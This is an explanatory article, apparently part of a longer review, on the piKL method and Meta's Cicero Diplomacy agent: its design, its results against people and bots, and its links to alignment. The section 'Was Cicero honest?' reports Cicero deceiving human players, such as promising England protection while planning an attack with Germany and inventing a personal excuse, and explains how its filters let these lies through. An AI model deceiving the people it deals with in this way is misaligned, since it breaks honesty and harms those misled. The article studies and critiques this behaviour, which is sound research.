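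In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and got perfect scores in 32% and 23% of games, respectively. Neither difference met the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The penalty's advantage over a plain best response in the Diplomacy tournament could also be chance. Neither experiment included an agent trained without human data, so the results don't measure how much that data contributed.

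The method has remained in use for Diplomacy. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, used piKL to compute target policies, with DipNet as the human anchor, and trained a language model to reproduce them one unit at a time. In a population of five bots playing without search, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. The researchers estimated that DipLLM used 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. They did not test it with people, so its advantage over Cicero has been shown only in play among bots.

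The developers of piKL3 said its main limitation was the large amount of human data it required, but Cornelisse and colleagues needed only half an hour of recordings for their driving agents. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction, D(τ ‖ π), which penalises an agent most for neglecting what humans often do. Jacob and colleagues had found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little. One effect of the penalty was to slow the drivers, which took 64 simulation steps on average to finish a scenario, compared with 38 for agents trained by ordinary self-play, which tended to rush. But in the 200 most difficult interactive scenarios, the penalised drivers caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, about three to four times their usual rate.

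## What does Cicero show about cooperation, honesty and alignment?

Diplodocus played without messages. In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs before they write their orders, and their agreements aren't binding. An agent for this game has to share people's language as well as their habits of play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which agents trained through self-play did well at their task but communicated in a way nobody could interpret. The paper's agent, Cicero, relies on human games at almost every stage. Lerer was one of the paper's four corresponding authors.

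### From a plan to a message

Copying people's messages and moves is not enough, because other players can easily fool a clone. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A cloned policy playing England gave a probability of about 94% to sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the clone changed to giving 85% to Belgium. In recorded games, people usually send such thanks only after a real agreement. The clone had learned that the thanks predict the move, but not that the agreement causes both.

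Cicero separates planning from talking. A planner chooses moves and passes them to a language model as an "intent", a set of planned moves for the sender and recipient of a message. The language model then writes the message. It has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 human games.

Recorded games contain messages and orders but no intents. The final orders are a poor substitute, since the sender may have lied or changed plans later. So the team trained another model to predict the orders that a conversation implied, leaving out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. A turn looked deceptive if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was likely to follow it. The model then labelled every message with the moves that the message seemed to propose. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found the right orders 97% of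 the time. If a player promised to move to Holland and then went elsewhere, the label would normally still be Holland. The language model could therefore learn to write messages that match the moves it is given, even from games in which people lied.

In an example from the paper, Cicero plays Austria and has asked Italy to support its move from Vienna to Bohemia. Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. To answer, Cicero first predicts what everyone will do. Its anchor policy depends on the conversation as well as the board, so Italy's request can change the predictions for both countries. piKL then shifts these predictions towards moves with higher expected value. It does this separately for each pair of Cicero and another player, because France, for instance, cannot react to a deal that Austria and Italy made in private.

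Next, Cicero chooses its own orders by maximising

expected score + 0.003 × log(anchor probability of the orders)

The second term is small, so it matters mainly when several options are about equally good. Cicero then prefers the one that best fits the conversation. For Italy's half of the intent, it considers orders that Italy is likely to accept and that a person might suggest, and picks the one that helps Cicero most. In the example, Italy's army in Tyrolia supports the move to Bohemia.

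The language model now writes candidate replies. In one, Cicero agrees to the trade and tells Italy that Austria's army in Serbia will support the move from Greece to Bulgaria. Filters then remove bad candidates. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in the league games they rejected 53% of messages. Another filter drops messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidates. If the choice matters enough, it removes the three that would leave Cicero worst off, and Cicero picks at random from the rest. Cicero plans again every time it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

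The planner's estimates of how good a position is come from self-play. Simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation, so copies of the agent played without messages, with a penalty for departing from human play. The model of human play behind that penalty predicted the orders of all seven players jointly, so it reflected the coordination that conversation produces among people. Self-play still improved on human data alone. When the team replaced these estimates with ones learned only from human games, Cicero's score against six agents that imitated people fell from 32.0% to 25.8%.

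### Forty games, and a harder test

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Nobody told its 82 opponents that an AI was in their game. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so an equal share would have been 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, which left its opponents an average of 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. After one game, a player mentioned that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion went no further.

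Cicero's result shows that an agent built on human data can negotiate well enough to win. The team did not test a version that learned to talk through self-play alone, so the result does not measure how much the human data contributed. The case against a self-play-only agent rests on the earlier language experiments and DORA's poor results.

It is also unclear how much of Cicero's success came from talking. Talking helped it coordinate with other players, but people coordinated better. Brown and colleagues counted the support orders between Cicero and other players that matched a move the supported player made. The average was 2.6 per game, and it would have been 2.1 if Cicero had played the orders it planned before any conversation. For human players, the average was 3.5.

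Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this independently in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. In each of 180 games among copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Copies sending the most useful kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies sending random messages from old games, well within the margin of error. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. But the copies share the same planner, so they probably need to talk less than players who plan differently.

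The researchers then ran 24 games in which people knew they were facing bots. Cicero won 20. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Cicero finished with more supply centres on average than people did as each of the seven powers, though its lead ranged from almost nothing as Italy to nearly seven as Austria.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiations began. An attempt counted as successful if the other player carried out a suggested order that was not in their original plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* that Cicero's real strength was knowing which moves to make.

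Cicero's design probably explains part of the persuasion result. It treats a conversation purely as information about the current turn's moves. It does not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game, and its intents cannot represent a reason or a question. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged both limits. A larger language model with richer intents might do better, so the result is stronger evidence about this 2022 system than about human-compatible agents in general.

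The players' knowledge that they faced bots may also have mattered, because people may not extend their conventions to a machine, even one that follows those conventions closely. They became fairly good at telling which opponents were Cicero and treated it differently, marking 273 of their roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of 2,276 messages to other people (2.0%). In an earlier experiment without dialogue, according to Brown and colleagues, a number of players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. This was one reason the researchers did not announce Cicero in the league.

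### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, another corresponding author, went further and wrote that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". Brown was more guarded at the launch, saying in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that the bot would sometimes strategically leave out information, such as its plan to attack the person it was talking to. Early versions were more deceptive and did badly, and filters that made Cicero lie less also made it play better.

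So honesty was partly a way to win. Meta AI titled one of its demonstration videos "Using honesty as a tactic". The caption names the speakers only as Andrew and Adam, and Adam is probably Lerer.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read the game transcripts and called Cicero an expert liar. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some goal other than telling the truth, so a system can deceive without having beliefs of its own. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England seemed convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. A change of plan cannot explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England after agreeing to the attack.

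Cicero's design suggests how this could happen. The consistency filter compares a message with Cicero's own orders for the current turn. A promise about what Cicero would do if someone invaded need not contradict any of those orders. If the promise leads England to leave itself open to attack, it raises Cicero's expected score, so the filter for messages that lower that score would let it through. Even direct contradictions could get through, since the consistency filter caught only 65% of them in a small test.

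Other examples do involve a change of plan. As France, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Nothing in the planner made an earlier promise binding. The network that estimates the value of a position takes the board and recent orders as input, but not messages, so a broken promise doesn't directly affect its estimate.

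A third kind of falsehood came mainly from the language model rather than from planning. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents contain only moves, so the excuse could not have come from the planner. People write such things in online games, and the language model had learned from millions of their messages. The team had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce made-up remarks about personal life and similar subjects, but the list couldn't catch them all.

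These transcripts contradict the claim that Cicero would never intentionally backstab, at least if one judges intention by behaviour. They do not show how often it deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a program that compares the moves players promise with the moves they make. It flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. But only about half of the flags were correct, and the program could not detect false offers of alliance, so the comparison is weak evidence that Cicero was more honest than the human players.

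The players had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of messages from other people. However, they were poor judges, and caught just five of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling them. Some of their suspicion may have come from Cicero's mistakes. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) shows Cicero asking Italy to move to Venice and later objecting to the same move, which could easily look like dishonesty.

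"Largely honest" therefore seems a fair description of what Cicero told people about its orders for the current turn, but not of its promises in general. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used Cicero's reward model to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A successful deception gains supply centres for one player and can take some from the victim, so estimating who stands to gain can help detect a deception when the wording may not. The more recent DipLLM plays only the version of Diplomacy without messages, so its results aren't evidence about negotiation or honesty.

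### Cooperation and alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Lerer's comments on Cicero were narrower. In a launch post quoted in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Diplomacy*, he said the project addressed how to combine planning and reinforcement learning with dialogue, and how to learn and plan in settings where people both compete and cooperate, which require an agent to understand human intentions. His homepage lists the papers on cooperation alongside work on proteins and other subjects, and doesn't present them as alignment research.

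The team as a whole and Meta explicitly linked Cicero to alignment. Brown and colleagues related their control of the language model to "aligning AI with intentions", and warned that the intentions might be harmful. The same technique could help teach someone a skill or defraud them. Meta AI added that aligning language models reliably with specific intentions and deciding what those intentions should be both remained open problems. Cicero's intents are only planned moves, and its planner chooses them to win. Getting a language model to express a plan faithfully is useful for alignment, but doesn't ensure that the plan is good.

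Cicero fits more naturally into cooperative AI, a research programme that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in *Nature* in 2021. In a passage that Brown and colleagues quote, Dafoe's group argues that real relationships almost always combine common and conflicting interests, which is why people need bargaining, trust, commitments and institutions. Dafoe's group gave Diplomacy as an example. Before OSP, Lerer and Peysakhovich had studied such conflicts in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). In these dilemmas, all players would do better by cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit the others, and shared conventions don't remove that temptation.

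A closer mathematical parallel is the way developers train chatbots from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. In a common version of the method, the chatbot then learns to maximise

expected reward − β × D(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the chatbot's current policy, π₀ is its policy before this stage of training, and β is the weight of the penalty. This is the piKL objective with different symbols, and for a fixed reward it has the same solution.

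The penalty mainly serves a different purpose in each case, though. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a chatbot that pursues it too hard can find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Staying close to the original policy limits this. In Diplomacy, the rules define the final score exactly, and the penalty is there because an agent that assumes inhuman play will misjudge its partners. The two purposes overlap, since Cicero's estimates of a position can also be wrong, and the chatbot's penalty also helps keep its answers in readable human language.

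The anchor can come from instructions instead of recordings of human play. Hengyuan Hu, who worked on Other-Play and Cicero, later helped develop InstructRL. Hu explains that a person using this method describes in ordinary language how an AI partner should play. A language model turns the instruction into a policy, which then serves as the anchor for reinforcement learning. This lets people choose the convention they want instead of getting the most common one in the data.

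None of these penalties makes an agent share its partner's interests. Cicero was rewarded for its own score, and it used its model of human behaviour to raise that score, whether by helping other players or attacking them. In the North Sea game, England's trust was useful to Cicero because it left England exposed. Deceiving people also requires knowing what they expect and how they talk. Human data can make the problem worse, because people routinely deceive one another in Diplomacy. The team removed the most suspicious turns when training the model that labelled intents, but the language model still learned from lies as well as honest messages.
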